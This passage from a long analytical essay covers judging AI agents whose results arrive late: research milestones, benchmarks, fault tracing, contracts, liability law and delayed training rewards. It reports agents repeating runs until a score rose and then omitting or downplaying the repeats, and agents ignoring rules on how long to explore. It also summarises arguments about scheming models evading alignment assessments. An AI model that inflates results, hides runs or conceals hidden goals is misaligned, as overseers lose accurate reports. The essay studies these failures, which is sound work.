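### Three claims in one report

An agent that reports on a research direction usually makes three claims, and the laboratory has to check them at different times.

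| Claim | How somebody checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The planned experiments are complete | Compares the plan with the logs and raw data | At hand-over |
| The report is truthful | Recalculates the results, looks for runs the report omits, and repeats the main experiment | Days to months later |
| The direction was a good choice | Compares the late outcome with the forecast and with other directions | After the year of ageing tests, or later |

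The completion criterion can require the first two. A report that the coating failed can satisfy both, and the laboratory should accept it as readily as a report that the coating worked. Otherwise, the agent's developers and users will have a reason to prefer flattering reports.

Even the eventual outcome doesn't settle the third claim, because whether a choice was good depends on what anyone could have known at the time and what else the laboratory could have funded.

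### Committing to predictions and stopping conditions

The laboratory should settle five things before the first experiment.

1. **Predictions.** Before each experiment, the agent writes down the result it expects, a range and a probability, in a file it can add to but not edit. Otherwise it can explain almost any result afterwards as support for the coating.
2. **The cheapest decisive test first.** A test is decisive if a bad result would end the direction.
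3. **Stopping conditions.** Each test has a result that ends the direction and a minimum amount of data that the agent must collect before anyone applies the rule. The minimum prevents the agent from dropping a good idea after one bad afternoon.
4. **Replication.** Somebody who took no part in the experiment repeats it from the written instructions and reports every attempt.
5. **A dated review.** On a fixed day, a named person compares the predictions with the results, checks what other researchers have published since, and decides whether to continue.

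The test with the lowest price isn't always the best one to start with. Suppose test A costs *a* and has a chance *q*ₐ of ending the direction, while test B costs *b* and has a chance *q*ᵦ. If the laboratory runs A first, it pays for B only when A goes well, so the average cost is *a* + (1 − *q*ₐ)*b*. Starting with B costs *b* + (1 − *q*ᵦ)*a*. Starting with A is cheaper when

*a* / *q*ₐ < *b* / *q*ᵦ.

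The laboratory can therefore divide each test's cost by its chance of ending the direction and start with the lowest result. A $500 test that one coating in 50 fails scores 25,000, while a $6,000 test that half of them fail scores 12,000 and should come first. This assumes that the tests fail independently.

### The coating on a budget of $120,000

Suppose the laboratory budgets $120,000 and 17 months for work on the coating. The late outcome is how much capacity the cells lose in a year of charging and discharging.

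| Milestone | Test | Cost | Agent's prediction | The direction ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, week 3 | Charge ten coated electrodes 50 times and inspect them under a microscope | $6,000 | 50% chance that the coating holds | The coating has cracked on more than two |
| 2, month 5 | Age 16 coated and 16 uncoated cells for three months | $24,000 | 40% chance that the coating saves 1 percentage point of capacity, otherwise nothing | The measured saving is below 0.5 points |
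| 3, month 17 | Age a larger set of both kinds for a year | $90,000 | 75% chance that a real saving at three months lasts | The result closes the direction either way |

For the second milestone, another team makes and tests half the cells of each kind, using only the written recipe.

In the laboratory's earlier batches, identical cells differed with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With *n* cells of each kind, the standard error of the measured saving is √(2/*n*) points, or 0.35 points when *n* is 16. About 8% of the time, the stopping rule would then end work on a coating that really saves 1 point, and it would let work on a useless one continue equally often. With three cells of each kind, both error rates would be 27%.

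If the agent's probabilities are right, the laboratory pays for the second milestone half the time and for the third about 21% of the time. It spends an average of $6,000 + $12,000 + $18,700, or about $37,000, per coating. It can therefore start three coatings for what it would spend taking one through every test regardless of the results.

The agent can't move money between milestones or extend the budget. It can ask for an exception in writing, but the head of research decides. A review in month 11, halfway through the long test, lets the laboratory stop if somebody else has published a better coating.

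Suppose the coating passes the first two milestones and fails the third. The agent ran the experiments and reported them truthfully, so the laboratory accepts that work. The failure is weak evidence against the choice, because the agent predicted only a 15% chance that the coating would pass all three (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75). If 20 unrelated directions with the same forecast all failed, the laboratory would have good reason to distrust the forecasts, since 20 failures would occur only about 4% of the time if the forecasts were accurate. The laboratory can learn something sooner by also taking the agent's second choice through the first two milestones, which would cost $18,000 on average at the same prices and odds. But the three-month result is only a proxy milestone, so the laboratory needs to check it against past coatings, as with any other proxy.

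### Designing experiments when scores come quickly

*TastyBench*, a project on measuring research judgement in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a research direction, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Agents have already done very well on a test of tactical taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight machine-learning problems on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 AI chip. Each run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two attempting each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

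The main score is a multiplier that measures how efficiently a model used the chip. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model ends with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

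These scores come from finished experiments, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the experiments were short, scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the researchers had already chosen the problems. The battery laboratory asked its agent to choose a direction and must wait a year for the score. Jaffe and Sherburn came a little closer to the laboratory's situation by hiding the scoring method on four problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

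The transcripts also show why the laboratory should know how much its cells vary before it tests the coating. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert measured the variation between identical runs in the first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway.

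Stopping a run early can also mean missing later improvements. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of its runs.

Agents' written predictions are useful but rough. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The newest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. In another test, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it used the chip 1.38 times as efficiently as before. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement, so the gain may be due to chance. If the gain is real, it could have come from the extra thinking or the wider reading that accompanied it, rather than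 from the predictions.

### Giving up too soon and claiming too much

Agents have done worse when they had to find the approach themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI excluded improvements outside the task's scope and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

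Both models claimed more than they had found. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The best score from many runs is partly due to luck, as with the winning email out of 100 versions. Replication also involves repeated runs, but it counts all of them.

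The same test produced an unusually clear case of stopping too soon. Fable 5.1, a newer model that probably knew the human researchers' method from its training data, tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. The researchers had already made the method work, so the direction was sound.

Epoch AI scored the agents on experiments it could run immediately, so it did not measure whether either method would matter years later. But the design suggests how an operator can test an agent's judgement without waiting. The battery laboratory could take a finished project, give an agent the evidence available at its start, ask which direction to pursue, and compare the answer with what happened. The project must have finished too recently for the agent to have learned the result in training.

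Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on expert opinion. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded Claude's papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

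The authors found no fault with the agents' opening ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but thought the agents misjudged when to drop them. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after about five hours it saw some positive results from the first and ignored the others. In the other project, the agent used small tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the deadline. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

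Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the second project in different software, used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Setting a separate budget for each milestone and requiring a minimum amount of data before the agent may reject an idea address both mistakes. Instructions alone may not be enough, because the Opus agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore.

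The agents completed the engineering and, unlike those in Epoch AI's test, reported their negative results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments to support a better story. The task may partly explain the difference, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score while these agents were answering questions. The grades need some caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to turn failed searches into negative findings.

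### What experts can tell in advance

An operator may prefer to ask experts whether a plan is good before spending anything on it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce such judgements about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had strong opinions and clearly preferred one proposal to the other. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks.

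Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Agreement among the experts was only 53% before discussion, and it reached 77% partly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in scores. The battery laboratory should expect less agreement on an ordinary pair of plans. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) sets a similar task, in which a model predicts which of two research ideas will work better and experiments determine the correct answer.

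Peer review offers longer-run evidence. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the 2014 papers for seven years. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but not at identifying the best ones.

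Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific value, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are closer together. Even so, the laboratory would do better to use an expert panel to remove weak plans than to rank the strong ones. It can then take several of the remaining plans through the first milestone.

### When the correction would come too late

A year of ageing tests will show the laboratory that its coating doesn't work, but in some research the test that would reveal an error is dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend.

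They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research. The results feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Developers deploy the model if the estimated risk is low enough. Even if the research agents are not scheming themselves, Bowkis and colleagues argue, the plan can fail in the following way:

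1. Researchers can't safely put a model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Somebody must judge how much those substitutes reveal about real use and which research directions deserve resources. People are systematically unreliable at such judgements.
3. Training on human approval makes agents' work look right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
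4. An assessment with such an error can lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Other sciences have recovered from long periods of error. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. They had decades to correct this mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may have to be right the first time.

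More studies won't necessarily help if they share an assumption. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the danger if it is, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a person reading ten reassuring reports may not notice that they all depend on the same one.

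Joe Carlsmith had already offered a more hopeful view in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that people can evaluate much empirical alignment work the way they evaluate ordinary science. If an agent reports that a new monitor catches more sabotage attempts in a test environment, another team can rerun the experiment, test the monitor on different attempts and check the agent's predictions. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as arguments about how much more capable systems will behave, because there are fewer experiments to check.

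The two positions are largely compatible. Replication can establish that the monitor works in the test environment, which is the sort of result Carlsmith means. Bowkis and colleagues base their argument mostly on the next step, which is using many such results to draw a conclusion about a stronger model in real use. They also point out that apparently clear-cut experiments involve judgement, for example about which behaviours to look for. The problem is less serious if results from weaker models carry over well to stronger ones, which researchers can partly test by predicting each new model's behaviour before they examine it.

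A staged release would expose some errors while they could do less harm. But a model that misbehaves only when it has real power could pass every early stage, just as Microsoft's gateway change ran for months before a combination of conditions made it fail. Developers should therefore treat such a deployment like the other irreversible steps and demand the evidence beforehand. In the assessment, they should list the assumptions that its studies share and state how much evidence would remain if each one were false.

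## Tracing a late failure and assigning responsibility

When the refund report stops on day 80, its error message names a missing column, which points fairly directly to the migration. The cause would be harder to find if the report ran but printed a wrong total, because any change to orders, payments or refunds since the last quarter-end could be responsible. The shop would have to find that change before it could decide who should have prevented the failure and who should pay for it.

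### Halving the history

Suppose the report was correct at the previous quarter-end, and developers and agents have made 60 changes since. A developer can find the change that introduced the fault by version bisection, which starts by running the report on the version halfway through the list. If the total is right, the fault came from a later change; otherwise, it came from that change or an earlier one. Repeating this halves the number of changes left to check each time, so searching 60 changes takes about six tests and searching 800 takes ten. Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, automates the search.

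According to *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026), the method requires a test that every version before the faulty change passes and every later version fails. For the shop, the test is to run the report with the clock set to the end of the quarter. But versions from before the migration can't read the new tables, so the developer also needs a copy of the same orders in the old table layout.

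Some old versions may no longer run. The developer can test a neighbouring version instead, as Git's manual suggests, but if several neighbours don't run either, the search may only narrow the cause to a group of versions.

Intermittent faults are harder to trace by binary search, because a single false pass sends the search into the wrong half. If a faulty version fails the test only half the time, running the test up to five times catches the fault 97% of the time. A search that checks six faulty versions this way would succeed about 83% of the time.

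The developer can run fewer tests by starting where faults are most likely. Gao and colleagues examined 8,172 bug reports from three large projects and found that half of the faulty changes were among the most recent 0.69% of the project's history, or about the last 1,400 changes in a project with 200,000. Using this pattern to choose which versions to test cut the number of tests by about 26% on average. The pattern is a poor guide to a quarter-end failure, because a fault that only a quarter-end can expose may have been introduced at any time since the previous quarter-end. The shop should instead learn where such faults are likely from earlier failures of the same kind.

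### Working back from the repair

Researchers often can't rerun old versions, so they work backward from the bug fix. The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, takes the lines that the fix removed or altered, finds the earlier change that last touched each one, and flags those changes as possible sources of the bug.

To measure how often this is right, *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) collected fixes whose developers had named the faulty change in the description. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) removed these clues from the descriptions of 79 of the cases, all in Java, and used them to compare ten existing methods with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent received the repository and the fix, but no instructions on how to search.

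| Method | Correct suspects | Wrong suspects | Share of suspects correct | Share of faulty changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 52 | 134 | 28% | 66% |
| SZZ, most recent suspect only | 37 | 32 | 54% | 47% |
| Best earlier agent method | 55 | 24 | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Code, average of three runs | 61 | 19 | 77% | 78% |

A manager who ranked agents or developers by the original method would blame the wrong change more often than the right one. Claude Code cost about 17 cents a case, and some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. After Kondo and colleagues corrected or removed the doubtful cases, 94% of the changes it flagged were the right ones. These cases may be easier than most, since a developer had already traced every one.

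SZZ would fail on the refund report. A developer repairs the report by editing the old finance program, which the migration never touched, so SZZ would trace the failure to whoever last changed those lines, perhaps years ago. Kondo and colleagues describe the same problem when a developer renames a function but forgets to update a program that calls it. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, adds that the method can't trace a fix that only adds lines, or find a faulty change that only deleted them. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AgentSZZ* that such gaps prevent SZZ from finding nearly a quarter of faulty changes.

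Claude Code did better partly because it usually read the list of change descriptions before looking at any code. Without the descriptions it was about as accurate, but it needed a third more commands. The shop should therefore require the agent to describe each change in words that somebody in finance would search for, such as "moves refund amounts out of the order row".

### When one failure has two causes

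In four of the 79 cases, an earlier change had introduced a latent defect, and a later change triggered it by using the code differently. When Kondo and colleagues ran the same test on these cases, it passed before the later change, failed after it and passed again after the repair. Bisection would have identified the later change in all four cases.

The shop's shipping module would fail this way if it returned a charge of zero for unknown countries and a developer opened the shop to foreign orders a year later.

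| | Domestic orders only | Foreign orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Module reports an error for an unknown country | Works | Customer can't check out |
| Module returns zero for an unknown country | Works | Parcels ship free |

Testing all four combinations shows that parcels ship free only when both changes are present. No test can establish who was responsible, because that depends on what each party knew and had agreed to. If the agent wrote "domestic addresses only" in its record, the developer had a warning and should have checked. If the specification required an error for unknown countries, the module was faulty at hand-over. If neither document covered such addresses, the shop specified the task badly and has little reason to blame anyone else.

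The later change can also be routine cleanup. If dual writing has kept the refund report working, bisection would point to whoever stopped filling the old table, even though the mistake was in the migration, which didn't update the finance program.

### What to record at hand-over

A developer who asks the agent on day 80 why it chose the new layout will usually be talking to a new session with no memory of the work. The answer will be a guess based on whatever records exist, so the shop should save records of the work on day 0.

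| Record | What it settles later |
|---|---|
| The exact version submitted, with a description of each change | Where to start the search |
| Model, its exact version, and the agent software | Which other work may share the fault |
| Instructions, and the files and pages the agent read | Whether the request or a source was wrong |
| Permissions, and who granted them | Whether the agent had more access than the job needed |
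| Approver, date, and the evidence they saw | Who accepted the risk, and what they could have known |
| Log of the agent's actions | What the agent did, and what it skipped |
| Later edits by people | Which parts are no longer the agent's work |

The shop needs the model version as well as the product name, because a vendor can put a new model behind the same name. If the shop learns that one model version overlooked the finance program, it can look for other migrations by that version before they fail too. The last row matters because an audit of public projects found that code credited to an agent is sometimes a person's work.

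The shop has to keep all this for longer than the outcome delay, in a place the agent can't edit. If a tool deletes its logs after 30 days, there is nothing to examine on day 80. The vendor often holds the logs, and Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that older technology contracts contain little about a customer's right to see them. The law firm Lander & Rogers advises customers to require the vendor to log the agent's actions and reasoning steps and to keep the logs for a stated period.

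### When cutting a corner pays

Suppose a contractor runs the agent for the shop and can save an amount *G* by skipping the search for other programs that read the order records. Let *q* be the chance that a resulting defect surfaces while a penalty is still possible, and *a* the chance that somebody then traces it to the contractor. The penalty is *L*. Because it comes later, it counts for only a fraction *d* of its size today. The expected penalty is the product of all four, so skipping the search doesn't pay when

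*G* < *q* · *a* · *d* · *L*.

With *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 4, the right side is 1.44, so a contractor who would save 1 by skipping the search does better to search. If poor records halve *a* to 0.4, the right side falls to 0.72 and the contractor does better to skip it. The shop would then have to raise the penalty *L* above 5.6 to make searching the better choice again.

Delay does most of its damage by lowering *q* and *a*, and little through *d*. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a penalty 80 days away still counts for 98% of its size, and one 13 months away counts for 90%. But if the contractor's responsibility ends on day 60, *q* is zero for a fault that appears at quarter-end, and no penalty, however large, will make the contractor look for it. Delay also lowers *a*, because logs expire, staff leave and later changes accumulate.

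Blaming the wrong party also weakens the incentive to take care. If a careful contractor has a chance *f* of paying the penalty by mistake, care only lowers the chance of paying from *q* · *a* to *f*, and the condition becomes *G* < (*q* · *a* − *f*) · *d* · *L*. With the original numbers and *f* = 0.2, the right side is again 0.72. Splitting the penalty equally between two contributors has the same effect on each of them.

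The condition covers only deliberate shortcuts. A contractor who has never heard of quarter-end reports isn't weighing *G* against anything, although a large penalty might encourage them to ask.

### Who can pay

The agent has no money to lose. The shop can stop using it or narrow its permissions, but that affects the agent's choices only if training has given it a reason to avoid those consequences.

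Even if nobody imposes a penalty, the operator bears the cost of lost sales, repairs and customer claims. Someone within the company may still gain from a shortcut, such as a manager who gets a bonus for finishing by June. A vendor can lose fees and future business, and may have to pay damages if the contract allows them.

Ideally, the penalty should fall on whoever could have avoided the failure most cheaply. If the instructions told the agent to search the access logs and it didn't, the vendor can best correct that in later models. If nobody asked for the search, or somebody gave the agent permissions it didn't need, the operator should pay. Companies may contest how responsibility is divided, as Amazon did when it blamed the Kiro incident on a role with the wrong permissions.

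### Holding money back

Builders have long worked for clients who can't see every defect at completion. A client commonly holds back a few per cent of each payment as retention money. The builder often gets half of it at completion and the rest after a defects-liability period, typically six or twelve months, during which the builder must repair faults.

For the shop, retention alone would probably be too small. Suppose the contractor charges $20,000 and saves $2,000 by skipping the search, with *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.98. The penalty must exceed $2,000 / 0.392, or about $5,100. Retention of 5% puts only $1,000 at risk. Adding a duty to repair the fault, which might cost $6,000, brings the total to $7,000, which is enough.

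The shop has to decide how long to hold the money. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies pay for work whose consequences appear gradually. The 2019 working-paper version considers a worker who chooses once, unseen, between careful and careless work. The client can commit to a payment plan but can't fine the worker. Waiting gives the client better evidence of the worker's choice, but the worker is less patient than the client and wants more money if payment comes later.

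If failures are the only evidence and careful work always fails at a lower rate, the best plan pays only if nothing has failed so far. The value of the evidence at time *t* is

*I*(*t*) = 1 − *S*₀(*t*) / *S*₁(*t*),

where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the chances that careless and careful work, respectively, have not failed by then. If care costs the worker an extra amount *k*, the deferred pay must be worth at least *k* / *I*(*t*) to the worker. With *r* as the difference between the two parties' interest rates, the client's expected cost is

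*e*^(*rt*) · *k* / *I*(*t*).

Suppose taking care costs $2,000, careless migrations fail at a rate of 2 a year and careful ones at 0.5 a year, and *r* is 10 percentage points. Then *I*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−1.5*t*).

| Payment date | Expected cost to the shop |
|---|---|
| 30 days | $17,400 |
| 90 days | $6,600 |
| 1 year | $2,800 |
| 22 months | $2,600 |
| 3 years | $2,700 |

After 30 days, careless work has usually not failed yet, so the shop needs a huge reward to make care worthwhile. Waiting beyond 22 months costs more than the extra evidence saves.

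The table assumes that the contractor has no better offer. If the shop must pay $20,000 to get anybody to take the job, it can put the whole amount at risk, and 26 days is long enough. When the contractor's other offers set the price, the best plan sometimes has two payment dates, an early one to make the job acceptable and a late one to use late evidence. Two dates are always enough if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but a contractor who does mind it will want the money spread over more dates.

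But a constant failure rate doesn't fit the refund report. For a quarter-end fault, *I*(*t*) stays flat until the quarter closes and then jumps, so the payment should come just after somebody has checked the report.

The shop can also pay on day 0 and reclaim the money after a failure. The contractor doesn't have to wait, but the money may be gone by the time the work fails. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) examines a similar choice for bank bonuses. In its model, an employee both wins business, which is visible at once, and checks it carefully, which shows only over time. An agent's speed is likewise visible at once and its care only later, so an operator who pays on delivery rewards only speed.

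A warranty is a promise to repair or refund if a fault appears within a stated period. It costs a careless vendor more than a careful one, so a vendor's willingness to offer a warranty is some evidence of quality. The period should end with an event, such as the second quarter-end, for the same reason that the observation window should.

### Permissions that grow with matured results

An operator can hold back permissions as well as money. The shop might require a second check on an agent's changes to live tables until 20 migrations in a row have reached final acceptance without a serious fault. Migrations still in their observation windows wouldn't count toward the 20.

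Twenty clean results rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, if the migrations are independent and similar. At one migration a week and 100 days to final acceptance, the shop would have all twenty results after about 33 weeks. By then the vendor may have replaced the model. The shop therefore has to keep a separate record for each combination of model, instructions and checks. When the model changes, it should take back some of the permissions until the new model has its own results.

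### When slower information helps

Delay doesn't always weaken enforcement. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who work together repeatedly but see each other's effort only through unreliable results. It finds that when the interest rate is low, reporting the accumulated results sooner reduces the possibilities for cooperation.

Suppose a careful vendor has a bad month 10% of the time, a careless one has a bad month 50% of the time, and carelessness saves the vendor 1 unit a month. If the shop penalises every bad month, the penalty must be at least 2.5 units to offset that saving, because carelessness raises the chance of a bad month by 40 percentage points. At that minimum, a careful vendor loses 0.25 units a month on average through bad luck.

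Now suppose the results come out every two months, and the shop penalises the vendor only if both months were bad. One careless month raises the chance of a penalty from 1% to 5%, so the penalty must be 25 units. A careful vendor is penalised 1% of the time, losing an average of 0.25 units every two months, half as much as before. This saving matters when the penalty is a break in the relationship, which harms both sides. The saving depends on the delay, because a vendor who learned that the first month had gone well could be careless in the second without risking the penalty.

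Because the penalty is ten times as large, the relationship has to be worth a great deal to the vendor, which requires a low interest rate. The result doesn't help with a single migration, or with a fault that does more harm every day. The shop should repair each fault as soon as it appears and delay only the decision about the vendor.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that cooperation can survive late results. If every result arrives within *K* periods, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any outcome that patient parties could sustain with immediate results. They do this by dividing the periods into *K* + 1 separate sequences. With monthly jobs and results that take up to three months, the shop responds in May to the January job, in June to the February job, and so on. Each sequence then works like a relationship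 with one job every four months, in which each result arrives before the next job.

The parties need more patience because the consequences come later. If cooperation without delay required them to value next month at least 90% as much as this month, cooperation with the delay requires about 97.4%, the fourth root of 0.9. They must also know which job each result belongs to, and the shop depends on its hand-over records for this.

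Many late outcomes have no firm deadline, and some never appear. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to such cases only when either there are just two parties and the results are almost perfectly accurate when they arrive, or the parties can exchange messages every period. The theorems show only that cooperation is possible, since the same parties could settle into not cooperating. These models fit reasonably well for a vendor that expects to keep the shop as a customer for years, but not for an agent session that ends on day 0 or a contractor who wants only one job.

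### What contracts and the law offer in late 2026

Under their standard terms, vendors owe customers very little for a defect that appears late. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide outputs "as is" and make the customer responsible for evaluating whether they suit its purpose. The terms exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and limit most other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms, as ConductAtlas (2026) quotes them, do not guarantee that "defects will be corrected". Clifford Chance says customers usually bear the risk of an agent's actions under such agreements, even when they have configured the agent correctly.

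Suppose the shop pays its vendor $500 a month, and a late fault costs it $120,000 in sales and $30,000 in staff time. The contract excludes liability for lost sales. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit recovery to $6,000, a fifth of the staff cost. If the cap counted only fees already paid and the shop became a customer on day 0, the limit would be about $1,500 on day 80. To recover even that, the shop would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is hard when the vendor has promised so little.

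European product liability law will soon become stricter, but the change won't help the shop with its own losses. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until the following day to align their laws with it, according to Inside Privacy. Only natural persons can claim compensation, for injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover a company's order records.

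They could matter a great deal to a company that sells agent-written software to consumers. Suppose an agent writes an update for a home heating controller, and a fault in it appears only in the first hard frost, when a customer's pipes burst.

- The customer has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. For injuries that take longer to appear, the limit is 25 years.
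- The manufacturer can't escape by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from an update within the manufacturer's control. It can escape by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a test in a cold room would probably have revealed this one.
- If another company's act also contributed, the manufacturer still owes the customer the full amount. It owes less only if the customer was partly at fault. This avoids the weak incentive that comes from splitting a penalty between contributors.
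- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured customer.
- Once the customer has shown a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer may rebut this. A company that kept no records of the agent's work will have little to rebut it with.

The directive doesn't say whether the company behind the coding agent counts as a maker of the update. The controller's manufacturer may therefore have to compensate the customer and then find that it can recover almost nothing under its contract with the AI vendor.

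Lawyers see some room for better terms. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* reports that many customers still buy agents under ordinary software contracts with a few extra clauses, while Vorys' *Agentic AI* argues that these contracts need to become more like service contracts. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* suggests that the vendor could run the agent itself and sell the finished work, and so remain responsible for its quality. The shop would then buy a completed migration, and could ask for a warranty through the second quarter-end, a liability cap based on the likely loss, and access to the logs for at least a year. The vendor would charge more for carrying the risk. Clifford Chance expects that customers who spend large sums can negotiate such terms, but that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. A small shop on a monthly plan will mostly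 have to protect itself by limiting what the agent may do and requiring a person to review important actions.

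## Training agents when the outcome arrives late

Training changes an agent's model directly, while contracts and permissions put pressure on the people and companies around the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt, from first action to last, is called an episode. A grader gives each episode a numerical reward, and the training software makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The reward enforces the completion criterion, but it can reflect only what the grader observes when the episode ends.

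### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a model on four attempts at the shop's migration, each on its own copy of the shop. All four pass the tests, but the model searches the access logs and repairs the refund report in only one of them. A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group. On day 0 all four score 1, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing about the search. If the developer deducts 0.1 for long runs and only the careful attempt runs long, it scores 0.9 against an average of 0.975, and training makes the search less likely.

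If the developer could grade the attempts after the quarter-end, the careful one would score 1 and the others 0. The careful attempt would then score 0.75 above the average, so training would strongly reinforce it. Instead, work with a defect that appears in month six earns the same reward as sound work. The chance of a defect surfacing in time is therefore zero in the earlier condition for deterring shortcuts.

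A developer who waits for the real result has very few chances to correct the model. If the outcome takes 180 days, the developer gets two rounds a year, compared with up to 8,760 for a test that takes an hour. Running a thousand migrations in parallel would give more evidence in each round, but the developer would still have to wait 180 days before using it to improve the model.

By the time the outcome arrives, the model may be long out of date. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, which would mean 864 versions in 180 days. It wants its training data to come from the current version, because learning from another version's actions is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far.

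### Finding the step that mattered

Developers also have to match a late result to the step responsible for it, a problem known as credit assignment. The shop's agent may have taken 400 steps, and on day 80 the developer learns only that the migration failed. Version bisection can identify the faulty change but not the step at which the agent should have searched the logs.

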